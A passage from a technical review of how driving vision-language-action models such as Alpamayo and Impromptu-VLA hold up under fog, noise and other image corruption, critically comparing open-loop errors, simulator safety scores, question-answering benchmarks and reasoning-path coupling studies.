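Several other results point to a sizeable random component. In a separate experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model with and without its written reasons. The runs with reasons used the same nominal settings as the main test, but ADE at σ = 30 was 1.97 m instead of 2.07 m. That is lower than the 2.01 m for clean images in the same experiment. Noise is unlikely to have improved the driving, so ADE can probably vary by up to 0.1 m between runs, which is more than the whole effect of six of the eight corruptions in the main test.

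Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested six standard image filters, and none reduced the average deviation by a statistically significant amount. Filtering reduced deviation by 9.8 m in cases that had deviated by more than 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m in cases below 10 m. They suggest that smoothing harms mildly affected images, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the filters had no effect. If deviation is partly random, cases picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme on the next run.

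Jeon and colleagues give a rough idea of how much paths vary without corruption. They generated six paths per scene with Alpamayo 1 and scored only the one closest to the human drive, which had an average error of 0.725 m. The single paths in *Lost in Fog* had an average error of 2.00 m. If the two sets of scenes were comparable, a typical path would be at least 1.3 m per waypoint from the best of the six. That is about 10 m on the scale used in *Lost in Fog*, close to the average deviation over all corruptions. The scenes weren't the same, so this only shows that chance could plausibly produce changes of this size.

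Sampling can't explain all of the change in Alpamayo R1's paths, because it should move some closer to the human drive and others further away, leaving the average error about the same. The error increases at σ = 50 and σ = 70 are far too consistent across 1,996 clips to be chance. Heavy noise makes the model plan worse, by a modest amount on average.

### Explanation changes as a warning signal

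Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose an alarm that goes off when the model's explanation differs from the one for the clean image. They count an event as unsafe if the path moves by more than 5 m. Over all eight corruptions, the alarm caught 64.7% of the unsafe events and went off in 10.2% of the other cases.

It was less reliable under heavier noise. At σ = 10 it caught 78.7% of the events and gave false alarms in 4.1% of the other cases. At σ = 70 it caught 63.3%, missing around 500 of roughly 1,400 events, and its false-alarm rate rose to 27.1%. In heavy fog it caught 60.0%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under severe noise the language decoder defaults to common phrases while the path goes wrong. They also found that the model's statements that the lane ahead was clear were just as firm with corrupted images as with clean ones.

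The alarm was correct 83.2% of the times it went off. That figure depends on how common the events are, and about 44% of the corrupted runs contained one. If only 1% did, the same alarm would be correct about 6% of the times it went off. The 5 m threshold probably corresponds to about 0.6 m per waypoint, so a correct alarm would often be for a harmless adjustment.

The biggest practical problem is that a car in fog has no clean version of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and don't claim to have a monitor that could run in a car. They suggest either comparing explanations from one moment to the next or training a small classifier that uses the explanation alone to predict large deviations, but they haven't yet tested either. Comparing explanations over time would require allowing for changes unrelated to image quality. An explanation should change when the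 car in front brakes, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues observed that Alpamayo's reasoning sometimes switches between turning left and turning right in consecutive steps.

A changed explanation may not mean a changed decision. *Lost in Fog* treats harmless rewording as negligible because 98.9% of the changed explanations contained a different action word or a different reference to an object, but in the follow-up, 71% of the changes kept the same category of action. Both can be true, since a new explanation may mention a different vehicle but the same action, such as slowing down. The amount of rewording was also almost unrelated to how far the path moved, so a monitor couldn't use it to rank alarms by severity.

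Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's explanation influences its path at all by replacing the written reason while keeping every other input the same. On an empty simulated road, inserting a statement that there was a pedestrian shortened the model's planned progress over two seconds by 0.35 m on average. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, which confirms that the procedure itself had no effect. When there was a pedestrian near the kerb, a false statement that the road was clear made the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. Without that statement, the car always stopped. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

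The explanation's influence on R1 was three to five times weaker. In *Lost in Fog*, a changed explanation may therefore often have accompanied a changed path without causing it, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. But suppressing the explanation entirely raised R1's ADE on clean images from 2.01 m to 2.31 m, about as much as the heaviest noise did. So generating an explanation seems to help R1, even if its content has only a weak effect. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested in a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data, and warn that explanations may have less influence on real footage.

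Because the written reason has more influence on the path in version 1.5, the alarm might work better there than it did on R1, but a wrong reason can also do more damage. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors Alpamayo 1.5 differently, by checking whether the reason and the path agree. Its test set contains 150 reason-path pairs from simulated drives. This check needs no clean image, but it could miss cases where fog hides a car and the model both reports a clear road and drives on.

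### Comparing answers with trajectories

Together, the two studies suggest that answer scores don't reflect changes in the path. Alpamayo 1.5 answered the same number of theory-test questions correctly in fog as with clean images, while heavy fog moved 47.3% of Alpamayo R1's paths by more than 5 m. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different versions of the model, different scenes and different kinds of fog. Mammen and colleagues blended patches of white haze into the image, while Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a physical model of how fog scatters light.

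Part of the contrast also comes from the choice of measure. Accuracy and ADE both compare an output with a reference, and both changed modestly. Accuracy on the nuScenes questions fell by up to 13% in relative terms, and ADE rose by up to 15%. The much larger figures come from comparing the path produced from each corrupted input with the path from the clean input. Mammen and colleagues don't report the share of answers that changed, which would be the equivalent measure for answers. An accuracy of 45.5% in both conditions could mean that no answer changed, or that a hundred correct answers became wrong while a hundred wrong ones became correct.

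A fairer comparison would test one version of Alpamayo on the same corrupted clips for both question answering and path planning, using several random seeds, and report changes in both the answers and the paths. Runs on the uncorrupted clips with different seeds would show how much change to expect from chance. Scoring the paths for collisions and departures from the road would separate dangerous changes from harmless ones.

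There is already good evidence that a model can get much worse at answering questions without getting worse at driving, although it doesn't come from corrupted images. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed parts of Alpamayo 1.5 to make it smaller and faster. The full model scored 73.2 on LingoQA, a set of driving questions on which always answering "yes" scores 37.6. After one existing pruning method removed 24% of the parameters, the LingoQA score fell to 34.2, but the driving score in a simulator rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Anyone who judged the smaller model by its answers would have rejected it, even though it drove about as well as the original. However, fog damages the model's input rather than the model itself, so bad images may not separate answering from driving in the way pruning did.

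## Impromptu-VLA scored against recordings and in a simulator

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo's paths only in open loop. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one driving model in both open loop and closed loop with the same degraded images.

The model is the 3-billion-parameter version of Impromptu-VLA. Chi, Gao and colleagues (*Impromptu VLA*, 2025) built it by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on about 80,000 clips of awkward road situations, such as roadworks and dirt tracks, and then on nuScenes. At each step, He and colleagues give the model one front-camera image and a text prompt with the car's current motion and its history over the past three seconds.

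The tests used 15 degradations, none of which imitates weather. Some replace the image with random noise, remove it, or shrink and re-enlarge it so that it loses detail. The rest act inside the model, on the tokens that the vision encoder produces from the image. Some of these discard between 50% and 90% of the tokens, either at random or with FastV, a method designed to keep the most important ones. Others shuffle the tokens so that content ends up in the wrong places. Only the missing and rescaled images resemble faults that a camera might have, such as a dead sensor or very poor focus.

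### The two tests

The open-loop test uses nuScenes. He and colleagues measure the distance between the planned and recorded positions one, two and three seconds ahead, and average the three distances.

The closed-loop test is NeuroNCAP, which Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) modelled on the European crash-avoidance tests for new cars. Each scenario starts from about 20 seconds of real nuScenes driving. A neural renderer trained on that recording generates what the cameras would see from positions the real car never occupied. The driving model plans a path from these images, the simulator moves the car one step along it, and the renderer produces the next images from the new position.

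Ljungbergh and colleagues place another vehicle so that the car will hit it in about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. The vehicle is standing in the car's lane, coming towards it in the same lane, or crossing from the side. A run without a collision scores 5. A run with one scores:

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

Here vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is what the impact speed would have been if the car had done nothing. If doing nothing would mean an impact at 50 km/h, a collision at 25 km/h scores 2. He and colleagues also score any run 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, which the original rules don't explicitly penalise. They ran each scenario 30 times and averaged the results.

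### Where the tests disagree

The table shows the undegraded result and ten of the 15 degradations.

| Degradation | Trajectory error (m) | Safety score (0–5) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Image replaced by noise | 0.323 (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% |
| Image removed | 0.333 (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% |
| Downsampled by 50% | 0.316 (+1.6%) | 1.473 (−5.3%) | 78.0% |
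| Downsampled by 75% | 0.318 (+2.3%) | 1.132 (−27.2%) | 83.9% |
| Downsampled by 90% | 0.319 (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% |
| 50% of tokens discarded (FastV) | 0.318 (+2.3%) | 1.284 (−17.4%) | 79.0% |
| 75% of tokens discarded (FastV) | 0.323 (+3.9%) | 1.478 (−5.0%) | 77.9% |
| 90% of tokens discarded (FastV) | 0.329 (+5.8%) | 1.456 (−6.4%) | 75.5% |
| Token positions shuffled | 0.317 (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4% |
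| Large blocks of tokens shuffled | 0.325 (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% |

Removing the image raises the trajectory error by 7.1% and lowers the safety score by 14.6%. Downsampling the image by 90% raises the error by 2.6% (8 millimetres) and lowers the score by 31.5% (about half a point). The percentages for error and safety can't be compared directly, because the error is a distance and the safety score has a maximum of 5.

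The two tests use different units, but their rankings of the 15 degradations can be compared, and they differ. Against the recordings, removing the image is the worst degradation and 90% downsampling is about average. In the simulator, 90% downsampling is the worst, so trajectory error would have misidentified the most dangerous degradation. Across all 15, the rank correlation between trajectory error and safety score is 0.38, meaning larger errors went with slightly safer driving, though a correlation of that size among 15 results could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues found a similarly poor match between displacement error and closed-loop driving when they compared planners on clean images.

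The two tests also use different parts of the plan, because the open-loop error covers three seconds of path while the simulator carries out only the first part before the model makes a new one. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a version of the driving model ReCogDrive with extra training in a simulator produced collision-free plans in 53.4% of open-loop tests, compared with 76.5% for a version with extra open-loop training. One possible reason is that the simulator executed only the first point of each plan, so the training did little to improve the rest.

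### Why recorded drives barely register a missing image

Impromptu-VLA's average error grows by only about two centimetres when its image is removed. The prompt still contains the car's speed and recent movement, and in most recorded driving the next three seconds are much like the last three.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem and credits an earlier model, AD-MLP, with exposing it. The paper reports that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. It also reports results for Ego-MLP, a small network without a camera that receives only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". Ego-MLP's average error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a planner that uses cameras all around the car as well as the car's motion. Impromptu-VLA's 0.333 m without an image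 is therefore roughly what a planner can achieve without camera input.

Li and colleagues then degraded VAD's images. Its error rose only slightly, from 0.37 m to 0.45 m in fog and 0.46 m with blank images. Halving the speed reported to VAD, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m.

Other open-loop measures showed the loss of vision more clearly than trajectory error did. The rate at which VAD's planned paths hit the edge of the road rose from 2.47% with clean images to 2.78% in fog and 3.71% with blank images. The collision rate with other road users fell slightly in fog, from 0.33% to 0.30%, but rose to 0.54% with blank images. So VAD still got useful information from the foggy images, even though its trajectory error was nearly the same with foggy images as with blank ones.

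Later studies found the same reliance in language-based planners. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) reports an average error of 0.39 m when its model receives no images, but 0.75 m when it receives images without the car's current state. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) found that the model it tested most closely also bypassed the images when it had data on the car's trajectory. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), VLMs that received a false value for the car's speed followed it instead of checking it against the images, and scored worse than random guessing.

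Straight, uneventful driving is only part of the explanation. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) removed one input at a time from a driving VLA on 120 clips with real bends in the road. Removing the motion history shifted the plan along the direction of travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 clips, with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual vehicle behaviour, the ratio was about 12. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement. That model therefore used its cameras mainly for steering, and its past speed largely determined how fast it planned to go. However, when *CausalDriveBench* (2026) masked the inputs of Alpamayo 1.5, both images and motion history strongly affected the path.

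The reliance may also depend on how many images the planner receives. The VLM planner in *KEPT* (2025) receives consecutive frames from the front camera, and adding the car's speed, acceleration and yaw lowered its error only from 0.71 m to 0.63 m. Consecutive frames contain evidence of speed, which a single image mostly lacks. Impromptu-VLA receives one image at a time, so it has to get the car's speed from the prompt.

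Using the car's measured speed is sensible, especially in fog, when wheel sensors still work. It becomes dangerous when something ahead requires the car to change its speed or course. NeuroNCAP consists entirely of such cases, so it can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in ordinary recorded driving.

### How much of the simulator result holds up

Impromptu-VLA collides in 76.6% of runs even with undegraded images. Every scenario is set up to cause a crash, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it would crash on ordinary roads, but the result is poor even for this test. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a simple rule that keeps the car at constant speed and brakes when its perception system detects an object less than two seconds ahead. The rule collided in 6% to 10% of runs with a stationary vehicle and in every frontal and side run. It still averaged about 2.66 points, compared with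 Impromptu-VLA's 1.555.

Planners can fail this test even when they detect the obstacle. UniAD, an earlier planner without a language model, detected 97% of stationary vehicles at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. It still hit them in 87.8% of runs when it ran without a separate step that corrects its path to avoid detected objects. Degrading the images can't make a planner much worse if it doesn't act on what it detects.

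Impromptu-VLA seems to have a similar problem. Without an image, it keeps 85% of its safety score and avoids a collision in 20.7% of runs, compared with 23.4% with one. A model can't detect an obstacle without an image, so it must avoid some collisions for other reasons, such as slowing down or turning anyway. Compared with this control, which works like DriveBench's blacked-out images, a clean image adds only 0.227 points to the safety score.

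Yet the model scores lower with 90% downsampling (1.066) than with no image (1.328). He and colleagues attribute the damage from downsampling to the loss of meaningful content that the encoder needs. That can't be the full explanation, since removing the image takes away all its content and does less harm. The degraded picture probably misleads the model, perhaps because a blurred road looks empty. If so, a car might do better to discard a badly blurred image than to plan from it.

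He and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate which differences are too large to be chance. Most runs score either 5 or close to 0, so the standard deviation across runs is about 2 points. NeuroNCAP uses 14 nuScenes recordings, not all of which suit all three types of scenario. If each recording provides at most one scenario of each type, there are at most 42 scenarios, or 1,260 runs per degradation. If those runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about ±0.16 points, or ±0.22 with half as many runs. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, which could widen the margin, while reusing the same random variations for every degradation could narrow it.

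By this standard, the 8.0% improvement from shuffling large blocks of tokens may well be due to chance, since it amounts to only 0.125 points. He et al. suggest that the scrambled scene made the model drive more cautiously. Comparing the car's speed with and without shuffling would test that explanation.

The results for discarding tokens are similarly unreliable. With FastV, discarding 50% of the tokens lowers the score by 17.4%, but discarding 90% lowers it by only 6.4%. The two scores differ by 0.172 points, barely outside the narrower margin, and with 15 degradations some pairs will differ by that much by chance. Random discarding shows no clear trend either, with falls of 12.4%, 10.2% and 10.2% as the share of discarded tokens rises.

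The result for images replaced by noise depends on a scoring rule. Collisions fell from 76.6% to 73.7%, but the share of runs in which the car left the drivable area rose from 1.5% to 5.4%. Under He and colleagues' stricter rule, each of those runs scores 0. Without that rule, the model would have scored higher with noise than with clean images if most of those runs had counted as collision-free.

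Fourteen of the 15 degradations lowered the score, but He and colleagues compare all of them with the same clean result. If that result was high by chance, nearly every degradation would look harmful. Even if none of them had any effect, the clean result would rank first or second out of 16 one time in eight.

Despite these doubts, heavy downsampling still lowers the score, by 0.423 points at 75% and 0.489 at 90%. These drops are several times the best-case margin of error and about twice the wider one, and the score falls steadily as downsampling increases. Removing the image probably does some harm too, but its 0.227-point drop is only just outside the wider margin. The effect on trajectory error is more consistent, since all 15 degradations increase it, but none by more than 2.2 centimetres.

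The size of the effects may depend on the set-up. Chi and colleagues reported a NeuroNCAP score of 2.15 and a collision rate of 65.5% for their 3B model, while He and colleagues obtained 1.555 and 76.6% for what appears to be the same model. Scoring 0 for leaving the drivable area can explain at most 0.075 points of the gap in scores. The rest of the gap is larger than the effect of any degradation that He and colleagues tested. They used the same set-up for every condition, so their comparison between clean and heavily downsampled images is still fair. But they tested only one model, and a planner that braked reliably for obstacles could lose more performance when its images got worse.

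### Trajectories in RoboDriveBench

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboDriveBench, a benchmark focused on weather that tests planned paths open-loop on nuScenes. Six of its conditions degrade the sensor data with darkness, excessive brightness, fog, snow, rain or motion blur, each at three severities. Five more conditions corrupt the text prompt.

Liao and colleagues' own planner, RoboDriveVLM, shows how much other sensors might help. With cameras alone, its average error was 0.43 m with clean images, 0.62 m in fog and 0.65 m in darkness. With lidar and radar added, the error was 0.39 m in clear conditions and 0.41 m in fog. The simulated fog also degraded the lidar data, so the benefit on real roads depends on whether that degradation was realistic.

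OpenEMMA, another language-based planner in the test, plans from one front image and five seconds of speed and curvature. Its error was 0.95 m with clean images and between 1.08 m and 1.10 m under all six sensor corruptions. Such different corruptions are unlikely to do equal damage to a planner that depends heavily on its camera. VAD's errors were similarly uniform in Li and colleagues' test, where fog, snow and rain each raised the error nearly as much as blank images did. OpenEMMA may likewise get a small benefit from its image and lose most of it under any corruption. Adding blank images to RoboDriveBench would test this.

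Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners are more robust to sensor corruption than UniAD and VAD, but that conclusion depends heavily on measuring robustness relative to each planner's result on uncorrupted input. Fog raised UniAD's collision rate more than fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.56%. OpenEMMA's rate barely changed, but it was already 0.58% in clear conditions.

Corrupting the prompt often did far more damage than corrupting the images. Deleting words, to imitate lost data packets, raised the error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM from 0.43 m to 1.92 m. Changing individual characters raised the error of DriveVLM, a third language-based planner, from 0.69 m to 1.83 m. Liao and colleagues think errors accumulated over DriveVLM's several steps of reasoning. Alternatively, the changes may have garbled the car's past positions, which DriveVLM also uses. Corrupting the positions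 and the instructions separately would show which matters more.

Some corrupted prompts left the planner with no usable path at all. Liao and colleagues include these failures in a score they call mean corruption L2:

MCL2 = (average error under corruption / average clean error) × (1 + invalid outputs / all outputs)

When simulated conversation in the car interfered with the prompt, about half of OpenEMMA's outputs (2,919) were invalid. Its MCL2 was 167%, where 100% means no change. The formula can at most double the error ratio, even if every output is invalid. The equivalent score for collisions can even improve when a planner fails, because an invalid output has no path to check for collisions. Under malicious prompts, which are attacks rather than ordinary corruptions, DriveVLM scored 83%, apparently safer than normal, despite 673 invalid outputs. In a real car, the outcome would depend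 on what the system does when it receives no path, which an open-loop test can't measure.

### Other simulator tests with degraded cameras

CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can vary the weather itself. The language-based driving system in *SimLingo* (2025) was tested in CARLA on secret routes and on 220 short routes, both in varied weather. The overall scores cover a mix of conditions, so to measure the effect of rain, researchers would need to run the same routes with the same traffic in clear weather and in rain.

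*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison, but for a planner without a language model. The study repeats each route in Longest6, a CARLA test set, with the camera, the lidar, or both corrupted throughout. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction, so a car can't score well just by stopping safely. The study mainly compares the planner with and without a component that adjusts how much it relies on each sensor.

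A test of robot arms offers a useful design for driving tests. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) uses ten tasks with 20 starting positions each, for 200 runs per corruption. The images start clean and become corrupted at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through a normal run. Every method gets the same starting positions and the same corruption times, which removes some of the chance variation between methods. A NeuroNCAP version could blur the camera shortly before or after the obstacle comes into view. The later blur would test whether the planner still brakes for a vehicle it has already seen.

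## Whether models that answer well also plan well: CausalDriveBench

Anyone who treats a question-answering score as evidence about driving assumes that models that answer better also plan better. *CausalDriveBench*, published in September 2026, tests this assumption on ten driving models and three general-purpose VLMs. Each model answers 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and predicts the car's path through them. It also predicts 1,000 paths for scenes in which something has supposedly changed. All the images are clean, so the results don't show how fog or noise affects the answers or the driving.

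### One scene, two tests

Suppose a car is driving towards a junction with a green light. A pedestrian is waiting by the crosswalk, and another car is parked on the right. CausalDriveBench classes the light as active, because without it the car would behave differently. The pedestrian is dormant, because she doesn't affect the car yet but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor, because it is visible but irrelevant.

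The questions test whether a model can tell these apart. A question might be whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, or whether removing the parked car would change anything. Five out of six questions are yes/no, and the rest have four options.

In the matching trajectory test, the model gets the same images and a sentence describing a change, such as the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk. It predicts whether the car would need to brake or steer, and the car's position at six moments over the next three seconds. The score is the average displacement error (ADE) from a reference path. Of the 1,000 paths, 209 take this form. For the other 791, the change is in the recent past, and the model must predict where the car would have gone instead.

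Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, plotted the reference paths one point at a time, so they are not recordings of actual driving. Software checked the points for collisions, lane departures and impossible movements, and a final audit rejected 177 of 1,177 paths. Each case has only one reference path, even when two responses might both be safe, such as braking for a pedestrian or steering around them.

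A bigger difficulty is that the change exists only in the text, while the cameras still show an empty crosswalk. A planner that relies on its cameras over the text will score badly here, even though we would often want a real car to do the same.

### The scores

The table gives each model's share of correct answers and three average errors in metres: against the recorded drive, with a described change in the present, and with a described change in the past. Only the last three models are general-purpose.

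| Model | Correct answers | Recorded drive | Change now | Past change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA 7B | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 2.97 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| Orion | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 4.73 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| ReCogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 | 4.30 | 1.97 |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 | 4.53 | 3.35 |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
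| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 | 5.07 | 2.12 |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 | 4.51 | 2.48 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 | 4.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 3.68 | 5.76 | 3.58 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 7.71 | 4.81 | 4.18 |

Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, is about 25 points above that, and four of the 13 are below it.

An independent check of 365 answers found only three errors, so wrong labels can't explain the low scores, but a habit of answering yes might. On distractor questions, which ask whether an eye-catching but irrelevant object is affecting the car, SimLingo scored 14.3% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Both did much better on another set of yes/no questions (72.5% and 66.4%), so they could evidently produce readable answers. Because distractor questions make up nearly half the benchmark, such a habit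 would lower the total score a lot, and that drop would be weak evidence of how well the model understands the road.

UniDrive-VLA had the lowest error against the recorded drives but ranked seventh at answering questions. WiseAD answered questions less accurately than chance, yet it had the lowest errors in both types of test where the text described a change. Its path shifted appropriately in 48.7% of those tests, more than twice the rate of any other driving model with published grades. Orion answered more than half the questions correctly but gave essentially the same path in 98.7% of the tests, whatever the text described.

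### What 13 models can rule out

*CausalDriveBench* reports a correlation of −0.1 between answer accuracy and planning error, measured against the recorded drive, and concludes that the two are statistically uncorrelated. (An appendix gives approximately 0.00, but the published averages give −0.10.) If accurate answers were reliable evidence of good planning, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a lower error means a better plan.

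The paper gives no confidence interval for the correlation. The standard calculation for 13 models puts the 95% interval at about −0.62 to 0.48. At −0.62, answer accuracy would account for 38% of the variation in trajectory error, making it a useful if imperfect guide. At 0.48, better answers would be associated with noticeably worse paths. The result therefore rules out little beyond a very strong correlation. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 29 models. For the ten driving models alone, the correlation is −0.19, with a wider interval of −0.73 to 0.50.

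These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the models as independent, when several are related. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA are both derived from Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also in the table.

The result also depends heavily on two models, Orion and InternVL-3.5-8B, which answer questions respectably but have planning errors of around 8 m. A plan to stand still would do about as badly for a car travelling at 4.6 m/s. Errors this large may reflect trouble with the benchmark's output format as much as poor planning. Orion also scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions, apparently because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Without these two models, the correlation would be −0.42. This shows how much two models can change the correlation in a sample this small, though dropping them after seeing the results isn't a legitimate way to estimate it.

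The tests with a described change match the questions more closely, and their results look worse for the assumption that models that answer well also plan well. The correlation between answer accuracy and planning error, calculated from the table, is 0.30 for present changes (interval −0.30 to 0.73) and 0.67 for past changes (0.19 to 0.89). On past changes, the models that answered better tended to plan worse, though I wouldn't make much of that.

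The format is unfamiliar to every planner, and the general-purpose models do badly at it. For the ten driving models alone, the figure drops to 0.54, with an interval that includes zero. Still, neither result supports the idea that models that answer better also plan better.

Even a precise correlation would have said little about driving in traffic, because the error against the recorded drive is an open-loop measure.

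### Agreement across models and within one

A correlation across models helps somebody choose between them, but it doesn't show whether a particular model plans badly in the scenes where it answers badly. For example, two models could both answer and plan worst at busy junctions, while one always answers better and the other always plans better. Each model's answers and plans would then improve or worsen together from scene to scene, even though the model with the better answers has the worse plans.

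Corruption tests that score a model's answers assume that a corruption such as fog affects its planning to a similar degree. *CausalDriveBench* could help check this assumption without new data, because each model gives an answer and a path together in the tests with a described change. Comparing a model's path errors after right and wrong answers, among scenes of similar difficulty, would show whether wrong answers go with larger path errors.

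Four of the driving models can be compared with a general-purpose model from the same family, though the matches aren't exact (ReCogDrive comes from InternVL3, and the benchmark tested InternVL-3.5). All four answer worse than the general-purpose model, by between 2.3 points for OpenREAD and 33.7 for Alpamayo 1.5. Yet three of the four have a lower error against the recorded drive. UniDrive-VLA's error, for example, is 0.68 m, compared with 3.68 m for Qwen3-VL-8B. Driving training would be expected to improve driving output, but choosing the model that answers better would still have meant choosing the worse planner in three of the four pairs.

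### How far a written reason moves the path

Some driving models write a reason before they plan, and experimenters can edit that reason without changing the images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They rewrote the stated decision, negated it, replaced it with one from another scene, or deleted the text. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the change in the plan caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to provide a reference for the size of the effects.

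The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres. Orion's figures come from nuScenes scenes and the others from NVIDIA's driving recordings.

| Model | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped | Deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
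| Orion | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds consistently to the meaning of the reason. Removing the text affects AutoVLA and Orion more than changing its meaning does. The largest effect of a changed meaning is 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. That's fair as a comparison with vision, but blanking every camera is an extreme change to compare against. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 m on average, which could matter a good deal next to a kerb or a cyclist.

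*CausalDriveBench* gave Alpamayo 1.5 five conflicting reasons, including an order to brake for a red light, and found no effect on its path. But it tested only one scene, an open junction with a green light. Manalu and colleagues, using 349 driving events, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues both changed the same model's driving by editing its reason. The written reason evidently can affect the path, even if it doesn't in every scene.

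A model's stated reason can also match its path without influencing it. AutoVLA went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 nuScenes scenes, even though changing the meaning of its reasons barely changed its path. Its prompt includes a driving instruction, so "turn left" could determine both the words and the path. Alpamayo 1.5 went to the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

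That last figure may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and Alpamayo's stated moves are often small nudges round an obstacle. A bend with a radius of one kilometre shifts the endpoint by about 2 m over 6.4 seconds at 10 m/s, so a car that nudges right on a road curving gently left can still finish on the left. Measuring the path from the centre of the lane would avoid this problem.

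The same study edited the images to remove an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. Dense fog can also hide a vehicle completely, though in these images the rest of the picture stayed clear. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the missing object, but its new paths didn't always carry out the manoeuvre those reasons described. Manalu and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened.

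Disturbing the model's input text while leaving the images unchanged gives a similar result. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) found that changes in the reasoning of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 were only weakly correlated with deviations in their paths. Some paths moved a long way with little change in the reasoning, and the reverse also happened. *Lost in Fog*, which disturbed the images instead, found a closer link within R1, though chance may have inflated it.

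All these experiments concern the reasoning a model writes before it plans. An answer to a test question is even less directly connected to the plan, because the model may never write that answer when it drives.

### When language does help

There is also evidence that language helps planning. R1 planned worse when Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped it from writing out its reasoning, but it had learned to do so before every plan, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation. It is fairer to compare models trained separately with and without reasoning. Manalu and colleagues report that Song and colleagues did this and found that planning could remain strong without generated reasoning but got worse without the other information supplied as text.

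A model can both answer and plan well. Cosmos-Reason-2, which had extra training in reasoning about the physical world, has both the best answers and the lowest error against recorded drives of the three general-purpose models. Impromptu-VLA 7B ranks second on answers and third on error. Both were built on Qwen2.5-VL, but the benchmark didn't include Qwen2.5-VL itself, so we can't tell how much training improved either ability.

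The choice of training reward probably matters too. *CausalDriveBench* reports that NVIDIA found that rewarding Alpamayo only for the quality of its reasoning made its trajectories worse, and that adding a reward for agreement between reasoning and trajectory prevented this. *CausalDriveBench* suggests that the agreement reward may also have caused Alpamayo's large drop in answer accuracy, by tying its language to typical driving. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from the trajectory, and its answer accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. But these models differ in much more than their rewards, and nobody has yet retrained one of them with the other's reward to check.

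## Corrupted medical images: MediMeta-C and the tests that followed

A weakness of corruption tests in medicine, as in driving, is that they usually score a much simpler output than the one people would act on. MediMeta-C, introduced by Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, scores a model on choosing one label for each image. Later tests come closer to what a clinician needs by scoring written answers and, in one case, the position of a structure in the image.

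### How MediMeta-C works

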